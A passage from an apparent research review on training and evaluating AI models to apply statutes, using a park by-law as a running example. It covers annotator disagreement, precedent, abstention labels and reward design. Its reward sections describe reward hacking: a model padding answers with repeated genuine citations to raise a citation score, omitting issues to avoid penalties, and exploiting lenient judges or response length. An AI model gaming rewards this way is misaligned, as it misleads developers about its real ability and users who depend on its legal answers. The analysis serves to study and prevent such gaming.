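| Rule, shortened | No method | Narrow | Broad | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
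| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Specifying a method usually reduced disagreement, but no single method worked best for every rule. The last column shows the best method for each rule, chosen after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance should expect a smaller reduction. Even 0.40 is a lot of disagreement, equivalent to one of five judges dissenting in 55% of conversations. The narrow method, which is closest to what a developer would want for statutes, barely reduced disagreement on the equality and caution rules.

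Restricting the permitted methods can raise entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it should, in principle, lower entropy or leave it unchanged. Suppose that ten of the twelve methods lead to "complies" and two lead to "does not comply". If a developer permits only those two and two of the others, the split goes from 10–2 to 2–2. Agreement rises only if the remaining methods lead to similar verdicts.

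For statutes, a developer also can't choose a method just because it produces agreement, since the choice affects which answers are correct. Textualist judges, who start from the ordinary meaning of the words, try to make that analysis objective by following stated principles. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, report that scholars dispute whether these principles are neutral. Some critics consider them flexible enough to support any outcome. If a country's courts follow one method, annotators should too. Otherwise, annotators can record the method each label depends on.

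A fixed method can turn a conflict into a definite answer. He and colleagues describe, but did not test, an American canon under which a court gives effect to neither of two provisions that truly contradict each other if the legislature adopted them together. The council passed S3 and S4 together, so neither would apply to the café's lorry on a market day, and S2 would govern. The lorry could not enter at noon but could at 9 pm. An annotator who knows that the town's courts follow this canon should label the noon delivery "prohibited". Without such a rule, the label remains "conflict".

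### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy is to change the wording until readers agree. He and colleagues had a small model rewrite five rules, while Qwen2.5-32B judged every version under the 12 methods. In one approach, the researchers showed the small model conversations that had caused disagreement and repeatedly kept the best of ten rewrites. In another, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with the following reward for each rewrite:

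reward = 0.8 × average agreement + 0.2 × similarity to the original

Agreement here is 1 minus the entropy, and similarity depends on how many characters the model changed. Seven people then checked whether each rewrite had substantially changed the rule's meaning.

The best rewrites that passed this check almost eliminated disagreement, lowering average entropy on the 5,000 test conversations from 0.27–0.41 under the original rules to 0.02–0.10. These figures come from one model applying 12 methods, so they don't show that different models, or lawyers, would agree about the new wording.

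Part of the large drop in disagreement probably comes from conversations that have nothing to do with the rule being applied. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the rewrite only requires that it "not promote or condone" them. A soup recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so readers can agree at once that it complies with the new rule. Two of the other four successful rewrites also turned a duty into a prohibition. Most of the annotators saw no substantial change in the torture rule, yet a response that stays silent where the original required opposition would now comply.

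The approach without reinforcement learning failed the check on four of the five rules. It replaced a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity with one that required a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, so agreement alone is a poor objective. He and colleagues recognise this when they call for a person to review the final wording.

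The developer has no authority to rewrite a statute. If S1 covered "anything with a motor", readers would agree about the three-wheeled cabin, but the by-law would also keep out mobility scooters, which the council never decided to do. Legislators also sometimes leave wording vague on purpose. As He and colleagues explain, this can help them agree on a text and leaves room for changing circumstances. Linna and Linna add that legislators use words like "reasonable" to hand decisions to the courts. The developer can still report disputed wording to the council, and can freely rewrite the annotators' instructions.

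### How court decisions move the edge

Courts can settle the meaning of a word without changing it. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, a 2024 paper on legal theory and AI alignment, describes how successive decisions about a phrase together determine which readings remain permissible. *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty, 2025) gives a precise account of this process. The account mainly concerns common law, in which rules emerge from court decisions, but it also works for a disputed word in a statute.

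*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) formalises how precedents constrain later courts. A precedent consists of the facts of the case, the outcome, and the reason, which is a set of facts favouring that outcome. By deciding the case, the court ranks its reason above the facts favouring the other side. Later courts may reach any outcome that doesn't contradict the existing rankings.

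Suppose that the moped decision from Heydari and Leowald is the first ruling on the by-law, and that it classifies the moped as a "motorcycle" under S1. It establishes this ranking:

{motor, dangerous speed} > {recreational use}

| New case | Facts in favour | Facts against | Is it a "motorcycle"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast motorised scooter | Motor, dangerous speed | Recreational use | Required |
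| Child's tricycle | None | Recreational use | Forbidden |
| Slow motorised scooter | Motor | Recreational use | Permitted either way |
| Fast scooter that a disabled rider needs | Motor, dangerous speed | Mobility aid | Permitted either way |

To let the fast scooter into the park at noon, a court would have to rank recreational use above a motor and dangerous speed together, which would contradict the moped decision. The slow scooter has only a motor, and no court has yet weighed a motor alone against recreational use. No court has weighed a disabled rider's need either. A case is labeled as one where S2 applies at noon if the classification is required, as one where S2 does not apply if it is forbidden, and as unclear if it is permitted.

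The labels also depend on the exact reason for the court's decision. If the moped court had relied on the motor alone, it would have ranked {motor} above {recreational use}, and later courts would have to treat the slow scooter as a motorcycle too. Linna and Linna point out that courts don't explicitly mark which part of a judgment is the binding reason. Annotators may therefore read the moped judgment differently and disagree about the slow scooter.

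Heydari and Leowald infer from Horty's account that the doubtful area shrinks as precedents accumulate. This seems right for combinations of facts that courts have already weighed, but inventors keep producing machines with new features, and courts sometimes contradict one another. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) analyzes a new case with three relevant precedents, two supporting one outcome and one supporting the other. Its model marks every case as 1, 0 or "?", where "?" means that no court has decided it. The "?" would be a poor label for abstention, because the fast scooter would be marked "?" until a court ruled on it, even though the moped decision already dictates the result.

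A label also needs a court and a date. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) includes both in a formal account of precedent. A UK Supreme Court decision can bind the High Court, for example, but not the reverse. A precedent can lose its force if a court with the power to overrule it does so, or if the court that made it disregarded a binding earlier decision. According to Linna and Linna, continental legal systems have no formal rule of binding precedent, though a consistent line of decisions from higher courts carries great weight. Legislatures also amend statutes, so annotators need the version in force at the time of the events. If a developer mixes undated labels from before and after the moped decision, the training data will contain opposite answers to the same question.

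### Two ways to label the by-law

A developer could have several lawyers answer each question and keep only the questions they agree on. A cheaper scheme would ask ordinary annotators and label a question "abstain" when they disagree. The table shows what each scheme would probably produce for the park, assuming that lawyers may report that the by-law has no answer but ordinary annotators must give one.

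| Question | Expert consensus | Abstain on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| May a motor car enter at noon? | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| May the three-wheeled cabin enter at noon? | Left out, because the lawyers split | Abstain |
| When must a driver pay the fine? | No section sets a date | Abstain if the guesses differ; "30 days" if they match |
| After the moped decision, may a fast motorised scooter enter at noon? | Prohibited | Abstain, if some annotators don't know of the decision |

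The consensus scheme produces only correct labels, but it leaves out the cabin, so a model would see no examples of unclear wording. The developer can fix this by also asking the lawyers whether a competent colleague could reasonably reach the opposite answer. A lawyer who considers the cabin a motor car may still accept that others could reasonably disagree, so the panel can agree that the case is unclear without agreeing on the result. Consensus can still be misleading, because lawyers with similar training may share one contested reading and never notice the alternative.

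The disagreement scheme has worse problems, because annotators make mistakes and a single mistake is enough to change a label. If each of five annotators independently gets an easy yes-or-no question wrong 5% of the time, they will fail to agree on about 23% of easy questions. The developer would then train the model to abstain on cases like the car at noon.

The scheme also gives contested cases and gaps the same label, although careful readers disagree only about contested cases. The cabin is contested because S1 contains words that might cover it. S5 plainly doesn't supply a due date, so annotators disagree about the date only if the developer makes them guess. If they all happen to guess 30 days, the scheme teaches the model to invent a deadline.

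The difference matters to the two drivers. The one charged with paying late has a complete defence, because no due date exists and a criminal court may not borrow one, but the one charged with driving the cabin into the park at noon has only an argument, which the court may reject. A model trained on a single "abstain" label could give both the same answer, that the law doesn't settle the matter, and the second driver might wrongly conclude that they faced no risk of a fine.

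Annotators can avoid this confusion by recording what kind of doubt they found and where it comes from. For the two drivers' questions, the records might look like this:

| | Due date | Three-wheeled cabin |
|---|---|---|
| What the text settles | The fine is 50 | S2 prohibits entry at noon if the cabin is a listed vehicle |
| What remains open | The date | Whether it is a listed vehicle |
| Words responsible | "by the due date" in S5 | "motor car" and "motorcycle" in S1 |
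| Kind of doubt | Gap | Unclear case |
| Could a new ruling change the label? | Yes, if a court has the power to set a date | Yes, if a court interprets S1 |
| Effect in a criminal case | No offence of paying late | Court interprets S1, and may resolve doubt in the driver's favour |

Each record would also include the legal system, the court, the date and the model's task. Anthropic's rules are vaguer than most by-laws, so we can't use the rate of disagreement among He and colleagues' judges to estimate how often lawyers would agree on records like these. A developer could measure this by having two panels label the same provisions independently and comparing their entries for the kind of doubt. Some lawyers will insist that the cabin is plainly a motor car, and the record can include the share of the panel who think so. Where the panels can't agree even on whether a question involves a gap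 or an unclear word, the developer should leave it out of training, because any reward would depend on which panel labelled it.

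## How is correct application of a statute rewarded, and how can the reward be gamed?

To train a model by reinforcement learning, the developer has to turn "applied the statute correctly" into a number. Three possible responses about the park show why this is difficult:

| Name | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Textual answer | May a motor car enter at noon? | Prohibited, because S1 lists motor cars and noon falls within the hours in S2 |
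| Danger answer | May a motor car enter at noon? | Prohibited, because S2 keeps out anything that could hurt a child |
| Bicycle answer | May a pedal bicycle enter at noon? | Prohibited, because a bicycle is a vehicle and noon falls within the hours in S2 |

The textual answer should score highest. The danger answer is right only by luck, and the bicycle answer is an over-extension.

### Rewarding only the result

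The simplest reward is 1 for the right result and 0 for anything else. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on three laws: the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law; HIPAA, an American law that protects medical information; and the EU AI Act. Each question described an event and named one law, and the model had to choose whether that law prohibited the event, permitted it or was unrelated to it. The prompt didn't include the law's text, so the model had to rely on what it had already learned about the law.

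The training and test cases came from an existing collection of 6,348, divided as follows:

| Law | Permitted | Prohibited | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 675 | 2,462 | 0 |
| HIPAA | 86 | 19 | 106 |
| EU AI Act | 1,029 | 971 | 1,000 |

Hu, Li and colleagues started with OpenThinker-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that another team had fine-tuned on maths, science and programming solutions. They first fine-tuned it on 5,080 worked answers to the legal questions, written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. A program had checked that the results were correct. They then used reinforcement learning on the same cases with the 1-or-0 reward and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the model.

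| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | EU AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.05% | 76.74% | 47.16% | 70.65% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 87.26% | 81.39% | 70.50% | 79.71% |
| After legal fine-tuning | 91.71% | 86.04% | 84.33% | 87.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.19% | 88.37% | 84.33% | 88.29% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement from the legal training. Reinforcement learning added less than a point to the average, or about four more correct answers in 1,271 test cases (three on the GDPR and one on HIPAA). The single HIPAA answer accounts for most of that rise, because the average weights each law equally and HIPAA had only about 43 test cases.

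The reward can still help. When Hu, Li and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the original Qwen model without the legal fine-tuning, accuracy on the AI Act rose by 20.34 points. A model that has already learned from worked answers to the same cases has less to gain. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning was also unreliable. In six other Qwen models of various sizes, it raised the average in three and lowered it in the other three.

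Accuracy on the "not applicable" cases would be the most useful measure of over-extension, but the researchers report accuracy only for each law, not for each label. Their totals do set a lower limit for the AI Act. The trained model made 94 errors on about 600 AI Act test cases. If the test set has the same mix as the full collection, about 200 of those cases were unrelated to the Act. The model's accuracy on these 200 could be anywhere from about 53%, if all 94 errors were among them, to 100%, if none were.

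None of the GDPR cases is unrelated to the GDPR, so a model that treats the regulation as relevant to every event would lose no reward for doing so. The permitted cases do penalise a model for finding breaches where there are none, but answering "prohibited" every time would still be right 78% of the time. If a developer used this reward on the park by-law with a similar mix of cases, a model that had barely learned where S2 stops applying would score highly.

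The three options also omit some answers that the park questions need. A model gets no reward for reporting that competent readers disagree about the three-wheeled cabin. Even the car at 9 pm is hard to label, because "permitted" and "not related" could both describe an event that S2 doesn't prohibit.

### How often a right answer has the wrong basis

Under a result-only reward, the danger answer and the textual answer both earn 1. One of the trained model's own responses shows a milder version of this problem. A property company had collected personal data without a legal basis, ignored a request to delete it, and made no "joint controllership agreement" with other organisations that handled it. The model correctly answered "prohibited", but it explained the third point by saying that organisations processing data together must agree on who is the "controller" and who is the "processor".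 Article 26, which it cited, covers organisations that jointly decide why and how to use the data, whereas a processor only acts on a controller's behalf. Hu, Li and colleagues describe the reasoning as logical and comprehensive. The other two breaches were enough to make the answer right, so a result-only reward would not penalise the mistake.

*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) measured how often models answer a legal question correctly but cite the wrong provision. The test used 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination, each with a verified answer and a verified governing provision. Four models (Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3.6 Flash) had to reason step by step. They weren't asked to cite statutes but usually did, so a program could check both the answer and the provision.

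| | Right answer, governing provision not cited | Wrong answer, governing provision cited |
|---|---|---|
| Civil law | 32.7–63.1% of responses | 2.7–12.1% |
| Criminal law | 24.0–42.4% | 15.2–21.7% |

Depending on the model, 34.9% to 66.3% of correct criminal-law answers did not cite the governing provision. A reward based only on the result would have given all of these answers full marks.

These figures overstate how often the reasoning was bad, because responses that cited nothing or relied on a different but relevant provision counted as misses. Multiple-choice questions also let a model reach the right option by eliminating the others. Even so, missing citations aren't the main problem. Across the models and both branches of law, 18% to 41% of the total were responses that gave the right answer but cited only other provisions. Many of these provisions were numbered close to the right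 one, so a reader who didn't look them up would have no reason to suspect them. When Gemma answered a civil-law question correctly without citing the governing provision, 42% of the articles it did cite were within 50 articles of the right one.

### Rewarding each issue that a court decided

A developer can reward the reasoning steps as well as the result. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) describes such a reward, built from LEGIT, a dataset of 24,406 South Korean civil and administrative judgments. A language model converted each judgment into a tree, with the claim at the top and the issues that decide it underneath. In one example, a dead man's family sues an insurer. Whether the insurer must pay depends on whether the death was an insured accident, which depends on whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external. The model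 under test reads the facts and the claim and predicts the court's order, and another language model grades its reasoning against the tree.

If the tree has *N* issues below the claim, the score out of 10 is

score = 5 × (1 if the final order is right, otherwise 0) + 2 × (issues mentioned ÷ *N*) + 3 × (issues decided correctly ÷ *N*)

Suppose a court dealt with both park questions by asking whether the machine was a vehicle under S1 and whether noon fell within the hours in S2. With two issues, each is worth 1 point if the response mentions it and another 1.5 if it is decided correctly. The textual answer earns all 10 points. The danger answer earns 5 for the right result and nothing for the issues, because it addresses neither. The bicycle answer earns 3.5 in total, with 2 for raising both issues, 1.5 for deciding the hours correctly, and nothing for its result.

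This reward therefore distinguishes the textual answer from the danger answer, but it gives partial credit for an over-extension. That may be reasonable, because an answer that addresses whether a bicycle is a vehicle has at least the right issue in view. But the score has no deduction for irrelevant issues, so the bicycle answer would lose no points if it also discussed S3 and S4, which concern lorries.

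The scheme depends on whoever marks the issues. Two groups of Korean lawyers independently marked about 300 issues in responses to 44 problems. Their scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, but smaller open models did worse, and one reached only 0.20. Lee and colleagues examined one of Google's models closely and found it more lenient than the lawyers because it sometimes treated similar but distinct legal concepts as the same. A model in training could exploit this leniency by using a phrase that sounds close to the right concept.

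The researchers then used the score as a reward for training Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. A larger Gemma model marked the responses during training, and Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the final test. Using a different marker for the test makes it less likely that the measured improvement came from learning the training marker's quirks.

| Training of Gemma-3-4B | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
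| None | 4.02 |
| Reward for the final order only | 4.31 |
| Reward for the order and the issues | 4.77 |

The untrained Gemma-3-27B, which has nearly seven times as many parameters, scored 4.82. The comparison in the table somewhat favours the issue-based reward, because the test uses the same scoring scheme. But the model trained on issues also predicted the final order correctly more often than the model trained only to predict that order. If this holds up, the issue-based reward also improves prediction of the final order. The researchers could afford to run each kind of training only once, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to chance.

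Training also had a side effect. The model became more accurate about the issues it discussed but mentioned fewer of them. The scoring rule doesn't directly encourage this, because a response earns points for mentioning an issue even if it decides the issue wrongly. But Lee and colleagues found that deciding a smaller issue wrongly damaged the conclusion above it more than leaving the issue out. With seven issues in a case, mentioning one and getting it wrong earns only 2/7, or about 0.29 points. If the mistake makes a wrong final order 6 percentage points more likely, the expected loss is 0.30 points, so omitting the issue scores slightly better. For someone who wants advice, though, an omitted issue can be as harmful as a wrong one, since an adviser who never mentions S4 can't warn the café's driver about market days.

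### Asking another model to mark the reasoning

LEGIT needs a court judgment for every training question. A cheaper approach is to have a language model judge the reasoning without a list of issues. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, did this when training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Chinese legal examination questions. Their reward had three parts:

reward = 0.9 × answer + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

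The answer and format scores are each 0 or 1, and the legal validity score is 0, 1 or 2. For legal validity, the judge considers whether the reasoning applies a rule to the facts, examines every option, and cites articles accurately and in the proper form.

A response with the right answer and the right format scores 1.0 if its reasoning is worthless and 1.2 if its reasoning is perfect. A response with the wrong answer scores only 0.3 even if the judge considers its reasoning perfect. The danger answer would therefore score between 1.0 and 1.2, depending on whether the judge noticed the problem, and the bicycle answer would score between 0.1 and 0.3.

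The weight on legal validity looks negligible, but the training method can magnify it. Cai and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives four correct and properly formatted answers about the car at noon. The judge gives two of them full marks for legal validity and the other two none, so the rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0. The mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If instead two answers were right and two wrong, all with worthless reasoning, the rewards would be 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing by the larger standard deviation would give the same advantages. So when every answer is right, the judge's score for the reasoning has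 as much influence as correctness normally does. This could teach a model to prefer the textual answer to the danger answer, but it magnifies the judge's mistakes just as much.

Those mistakes may be common, because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model the researchers were training, and it answered only 29.9% of their test questions correctly. During training, the judge could compare a response with the correct answer, but that answer came without any reasoning. If the correct answer is "prohibited", a weak judge may well accept any fluent argument for prohibition, including one about children's safety.

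Adding the legal validity score made training faster and improved accuracy on the test questions. The score was meant to improve the quality of the model's step-by-step reasoning, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate this. The improvement in accuracy doesn't show that the model now gives better reasons.

### Raising a citation score without citing better law

A program can check citations without having to judge an argument. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, tried a reward based on whether the statutes that a model cites are genuine. For each citation, software looks up the closest real provision and checks that the name, the article number and the quoted words match it. The reward is

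genuine citations ÷ all citations

or 0 if the response cites nothing.

Suppose a driver asks when to pay the fine. The model correctly cites S5, then an invented S6 that gives the driver 30 days. One of its two citations is genuine, so it earns 0.5. If it cites S5 nine more times, ten of its eleven citations are genuine and it earns 0.91, even though the driver still gets the invented deadline.

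The researchers checked whether this would happen in real training. They took a version of Qwen3-8B that they had fine-tuned on Chinese legal cases and trained it further with GRPO, adding the citation reward to their usual rewards for getting the case right. They trained a second copy with a method, described below, that can switch the citation reward off.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Citation reward always on | Citation reward switched off when unhelpful |
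|---|---|---|---|
| Citation reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Score for applying statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

When the reward was always on, the model earned nearly the maximum but hardly improved at applying statutes. It repeatedly cited the same genuine provisions, which lowered the share of its citations that were false.

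Judging from the averages, dilution seems to explain most of the increase but perhaps not all of it. Before reinforcement learning, a typical response had about 1.5 false citations (46% of 3.18 citations). If that number had stayed the same while total citations rose to 12.46, the reward would have reached about 0.88. The actual reward was 0.934, which corresponds to roughly 0.8 false citations per response, so the model may also have invented fewer statutes. The estimate is rough because it multiplies the average share of false citations by the average number of citations, which may not equal the average number of false citations.

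The method in the last column trains with one auxiliary reward at a time and regularly tests the model on separate cases. When the best test score stops improving by a set amount, the method drops that reward and restores the best earlier version of the model. In a larger experiment with six auxiliary rewards, Hu, Xiao and colleagues found overall scores of 0.7684 with none of the six, 0.7671 with all six left on, and 0.7786 with the new method. These differences are small, and the method works only as well as the test used to decide when to drop a reward. If a developer tested the model only on whether cars may enter at noon, the model would keep preferring the danger answer and the test scores would not show the problem.

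A developer could also repair the formula by counting each provision once. An answer citing S5 and the invented S6 would then earn 0.5 however often it repeated S5. The model could still pad its answer with real but irrelevant sections, such as the rule about café deliveries, and catching that requires a check for relevance. Another of the six auxiliary rewards uses Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the cited statutes support the conclusion, but this brings back the reliance on a judge model.

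The citation reward is also the only one here under which the bicycle answer can get full marks. If each of the three park responses quotes S2 accurately once and cites nothing else, they earn the following:

| Reward | Textual answer | Danger answer | Bicycle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only (Hu, Li and colleagues) | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Issues (Lee and colleagues), strict marker | 10 of 10 | 5 | 3.5 |
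| Answer and judge model (Cai and colleagues) | 1.2 of 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Share of genuine citations (Hu, Xiao and colleagues) | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |

S2 is a real section, so quoting it accurately counts as a genuine citation even when the response misapplies it. Hu, Xiao and colleagues always combined the citation reward with others, which would penalise a wrong result but not the danger answer's result, because that result is right.

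### Citations can change while answers stay the same

If a model works out its answer from the provision it cites, better citations should lead to better answers. Liao tested how closely the two are connected by adding one sentence to the prompt for the civil-law questions, telling the models they could reason without naming an article if they weren't sure of its number.

| Model | Correct answers: before → after | Responses citing an article: before → after |
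|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 74.7% → 72.4% | 96.4% → 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.1% → 38.0% | 89.7% → 4.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.5% → 42.5% | 79.5% → 5.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.3% → 71.5% | 70.7% → 5.3% |

Three of the models almost stopped citing articles, and their accuracy barely changed. Many of the lost citations were probably wrong. When Liao asked these three models for the governing provision and allowed three guesses, they found it for 5% to 7% of the civil-law questions. Qwen found it for 42%, and also kept citing most often and lost some accuracy. This is consistent with Qwen relying more on provisions it could recall, but a 2.3-point difference in one model is weak evidence.

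This experiment used prompts, not training, so it doesn't show what training would do. It also doesn't show that models answer without using the law, since a model can apply a rule without being able to cite its number. Liao claims only that citations and answers can change separately, which is reason enough for a developer not to treat an improvement in one as evidence of an improvement in the other. A reward that penalised false citations but allowed responses with none could train a model to stop citing without changing its answers. Giving no credit to responses without citations, as Hu, Xiao and colleagues do, prevents this but encourages a model to name an article even when it can't identify the right one.

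Allowing a model to leave out an article number permits a small form of abstention, based on the limits of the model's knowledge. The law provides an answer, but the model can't supply the number of the governing article. A model that indicates this is more useful than one that guesses the number, even if its final answer is no more accurate.

Liao proposes that tests of legal models should score the answer and the governing provision together. A developer could train with a reward that gives credit only when both are right. This would withhold credit from many of the Taiwanese responses that reached the right option through the wrong article. It would still give credit to the danger answer, which reaches the right result and cites the right section but misstates its content.

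### Choosing cases that expose the wrong reason

Lenient or weak judges may miss a bad reason, but a reward based only on the result can still penalise it if the developer chooses the training questions well. Suppose a model always decides by asking whether something could hurt a child. It earns full marks on the car at noon, but the same reasoning leads it to answer "prohibited" for a fast cyclist at noon, which is wrong and earns nothing. If one question in five is of this second kind, this model averages 0.8 and a model that applies S1 averages 1. Without such questions, both average 1 and the reward does not favour either.

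These questions can follow the dog-and-monkey experiment by Nunes and colleagues, whose cases separate a rule's text from its purpose. Each question needs a label that competent readers accept, so the cyclist case works better than the memorial lorry case.

A model might still learn that bicycles are always allowed instead of checking the list in S1. The developer can test for this by adding "bicycle" to S1 and asking again, which changes the correct answer from "not prohibited" to "prohibited". A model that has memorised a fact about bicycles will get one of the two versions wrong. The training questions in *Context Reasoner* could not include this check because they named the law without supplying its text. When the prompt includes the text, a developer can write many such pairs and score them with the plain 1-or-0 reward, without a judge model to assess the reasoning.

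## How can a reward model learn to prefer a justified abstention?

A program can check the answer "prohibited" against a known result, but it can't easily check an explanation of why S5 leaves the due date open. A developer can instead train a reward model on preference pairs until it scores such explanations above invented deadlines.

Ready-made judge models are bad at preferring a justified refusal. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models a set of passages and two responses, a refusal and a substantive answer. A model got credit only if it picked the better response in both orders, so guessing would earn 25%. OpenAI's o1 chose the substantive answer in 96.0% of pairs when the passages supported it, but chose the refusal in only 48.4% when they didn't. Skywork-70B, a model built to compare responses, scored 82.4% and 11.2%. Xu and colleagues suspect that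 the models are biased towards responses with concrete content, and think that training models as judges may make this worse.

### From 100 questions to 1,220 preference pairs

Franzone and colleagues tried to correct this for legal questions with a dataset called LegalRewardBench. Its 100 questions come from *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026). Butler and Butler sampled passages from the Judicial College of Victoria's Criminal Charge Book, a reference work on criminal law rather than a statute. They wrote each question so that, as far as possible, only its own passage would answer it.

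The researchers turned the questions into preference pairs in four steps:

1. They gave each question six contexts of ten passages. Three contexts contained the supporting passage and nine distractors, and three contained only distractors. They chose the distractors at random, by keyword search or by a search for similar meaning.
2. Four open models, with 14 billion to 744 billion parameters, answered every question in every context. This produced 2,400 responses.
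3. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each response as an attempt, an abstention or unusable. It also labelled each attempt for faithfulness (whether the passages support it), correctness (whether it reaches the expert's conclusion) and completeness (whether it includes the essential rule or exception).
4. A fixed rule compared every two responses to the same prompt, 3,600 comparisons in all. If the supporting passage was present, the rule looked at behaviour, faithfulness, correctness and completeness in that order, and the first difference decided the pair. If the passage was absent, abstaining beat attempting and nothing else counted. The researchers discarded ties.

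This left 1,220 pairs. Average lengths are in tokens.

| Difference that decided the pair | Pairs | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage present: an attempt beats an abstention | 610 | 94 tokens | 11 tokens |
| Passage absent: an abstention beats an attempt | 347 | 12 tokens | 104 tokens |
| Faithfulness, correctness or completeness of two attempts | 263 | 77 tokens | 78 tokens |

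False abstentions are the largest group, because the models did not attempt an answer roughly a quarter of the time even when they had the supporting passage. Without that passage, they correctly abstained in 95.0% of cases when the distractors were random, but in only about 74% when a search had picked distractors that resembled the question. The 74% figure is more relevant to statutes, since S5 looks very much like an answer to a question about the due date.

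A reward model can't learn from the rule what makes an abstention justified. Two abstentions always tie, so a curt "insufficient context" is never paired with a careful account of what is missing. Partial answers do worse, because the labelling instructions count a response as an attempt if it gives any legal conclusion, even with caveats. "The fine is 50, but no section sets a date" would probably count as an attempt, and in a context marked unanswerable it would lose to the curt refusal.

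### What DPO changes

Franzone and colleagues trained language models on these pairs with DPO and then used the models' own probabilities as scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model, in which training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. They showed that the best possible model under that objective satisfies

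reward(*x*, *r*) = β log [π(*r* | *x*) ÷ π_ref(*r* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

The last term depends only on the prompt *x*, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. What remains depends only on the language model and the reference model, and training can therefore skip the separate reward model. The DPO loss is

loss = −E [ log σ( β log [π_θ(*r*⁺ | *x*) ÷ π_ref(*r*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π_θ(*r*⁻ | *x*) ÷ π_ref(*r*⁻ | *x*)] ) ]

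- *x* is the prompt, here the instructions, the passages and the question.
- *r*⁺ is the better response and *r*⁻ the worse one.
- π_θ(*r* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response, and θ stands for its parameters.
- π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training.
- β sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. Franzone and colleagues used 0.1.
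- σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all the pairs.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the better response by 3 and lowers that of the worse one by 3, the difference is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and the loss falls to about 0.44.

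Supervised fine-tuning lacks the second half of this comparison, so it can also make a similar bad response more probable. Ministral-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, ranked 56.4% of the 156 test pairs correctly before training, 58.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 91.7% after DPO on the same data. The test favours DPO because DPO trains models to rank pairs.

### How length can decide the winner

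DPO compares each response with the reference model, but the scores in this experiment don't use it. Each score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, except on the legal pairs, where it is their average.

Take a refusal of 12 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, and an answer of 60 tokens that averages −0.5.

| | Refusal | Answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
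| Summed | −12 | −30 | Refusal |
| Averaged | −1.0 | −0.5 | Answer |

Neither formula is reliably right here. Given the same passages, the sum ranks the refusal first and the average ranks the answer first, whether or not the supporting passage is among them. The refusal should rank first only if that passage is missing.

DPO trains on summed scores, so a model it has trained can also still favor the wrong response when scored by the average. Suppose the refusal is the better response and training moves each summed score by 3, as above, to −9 for the refusal and −33 for the answer. The loss has fallen, but the averages are now −0.75 and −0.55, so the answer still has the higher average. *SimPO* (2024), which proposes training directly on the average, cites evidence that models trained with DPO can rank pairs no better than chance by average log-probability.

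The model could also learn a shortcut based on length during training. Among the 957 pairs that contain an abstention, the longer response is usually better in the group of 610 and worse in the group of 347. A model that always preferred the longer response would get about 64% of these pairs right without using the passages.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also found DPO exploiting length on two standard, general datasets of human preferences, and added a length penalty to the objective. The penalty shortens responses, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that length still explained 19–37% of the variation in DPO's implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings with that penalty.

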